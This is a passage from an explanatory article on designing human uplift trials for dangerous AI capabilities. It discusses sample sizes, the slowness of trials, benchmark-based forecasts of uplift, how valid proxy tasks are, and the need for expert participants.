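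Vaccaro and colleagues want a trial to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. If about 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the laboratory trial, detecting a fivefold uplift would take roughly 50 people per group. Detecting a doubling would take more than 400 per group, and a trial that large would cost even more. The laboratory trial was large enough to detect a fivefold uplift but far too small to detect a doubling, so whether it was big enough depends on how much uplift is dangerous. A doubling could matter a great deal if many people attempted the attack.

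They also warn against treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety, and say researchers should instead show that the uplift is below a limit chosen beforehand. They oppose relying on strict corrections for multiple comparisons, like the one in the Amazon trial, because these make real dangers easier to miss.

The slowness of these trials is probably the harder problem. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results were published in February 2026. RAND published its chatbot trial on May 28, 2026, and four weeks later published the experiment in which an agent solved all the same challenges. If a company waited for results like these before each release, it would often have a newer model by the time the results arrived.

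Vaccaro and colleagues accept this and propose to forecast uplift from benchmark scores, using the results of earlier trials:

*U* ≈ *β*₁*B*₁ + *β*₂*B*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*B*ₙ

Here *B*₁ is a model's score on one benchmark, and *β*₁ is how strongly that score has been associated with uplift in the past. Developers would run a new trial only as an occasional check or when the forecast crossed a threshold.

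A formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores would save a lot of time, but there is little data to fit it with. One list of public trials has nine entries, which use different tasks and measures. The relationship between scores and uplift can also change, because people can find a better way to use a model while its benchmark scores stay the same. For example, a formula fitted to people using chatbots would probably have missed the effect of agents.

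Researchers can't ethically let people carry out a real attack, so they substitute safer tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones before relying on a substitute. In the main text they ask that a substitute explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, but in the appendix they recommend a correlation of only 0.25, which would explain about 6%. Even the stricter standard allows most of the variation to go unexplained, so a small uplift on the safe task would be weak evidence that uplift on the dangerous one is also small.

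Trials of the newest models may also need experts as participants, who are harder to recruit than students and cost more. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known biological or chemical weapons. The company's assessment therefore focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work, and trials of that question need expert participants. The reviewers urge Anthropic to run more evaluations with people.
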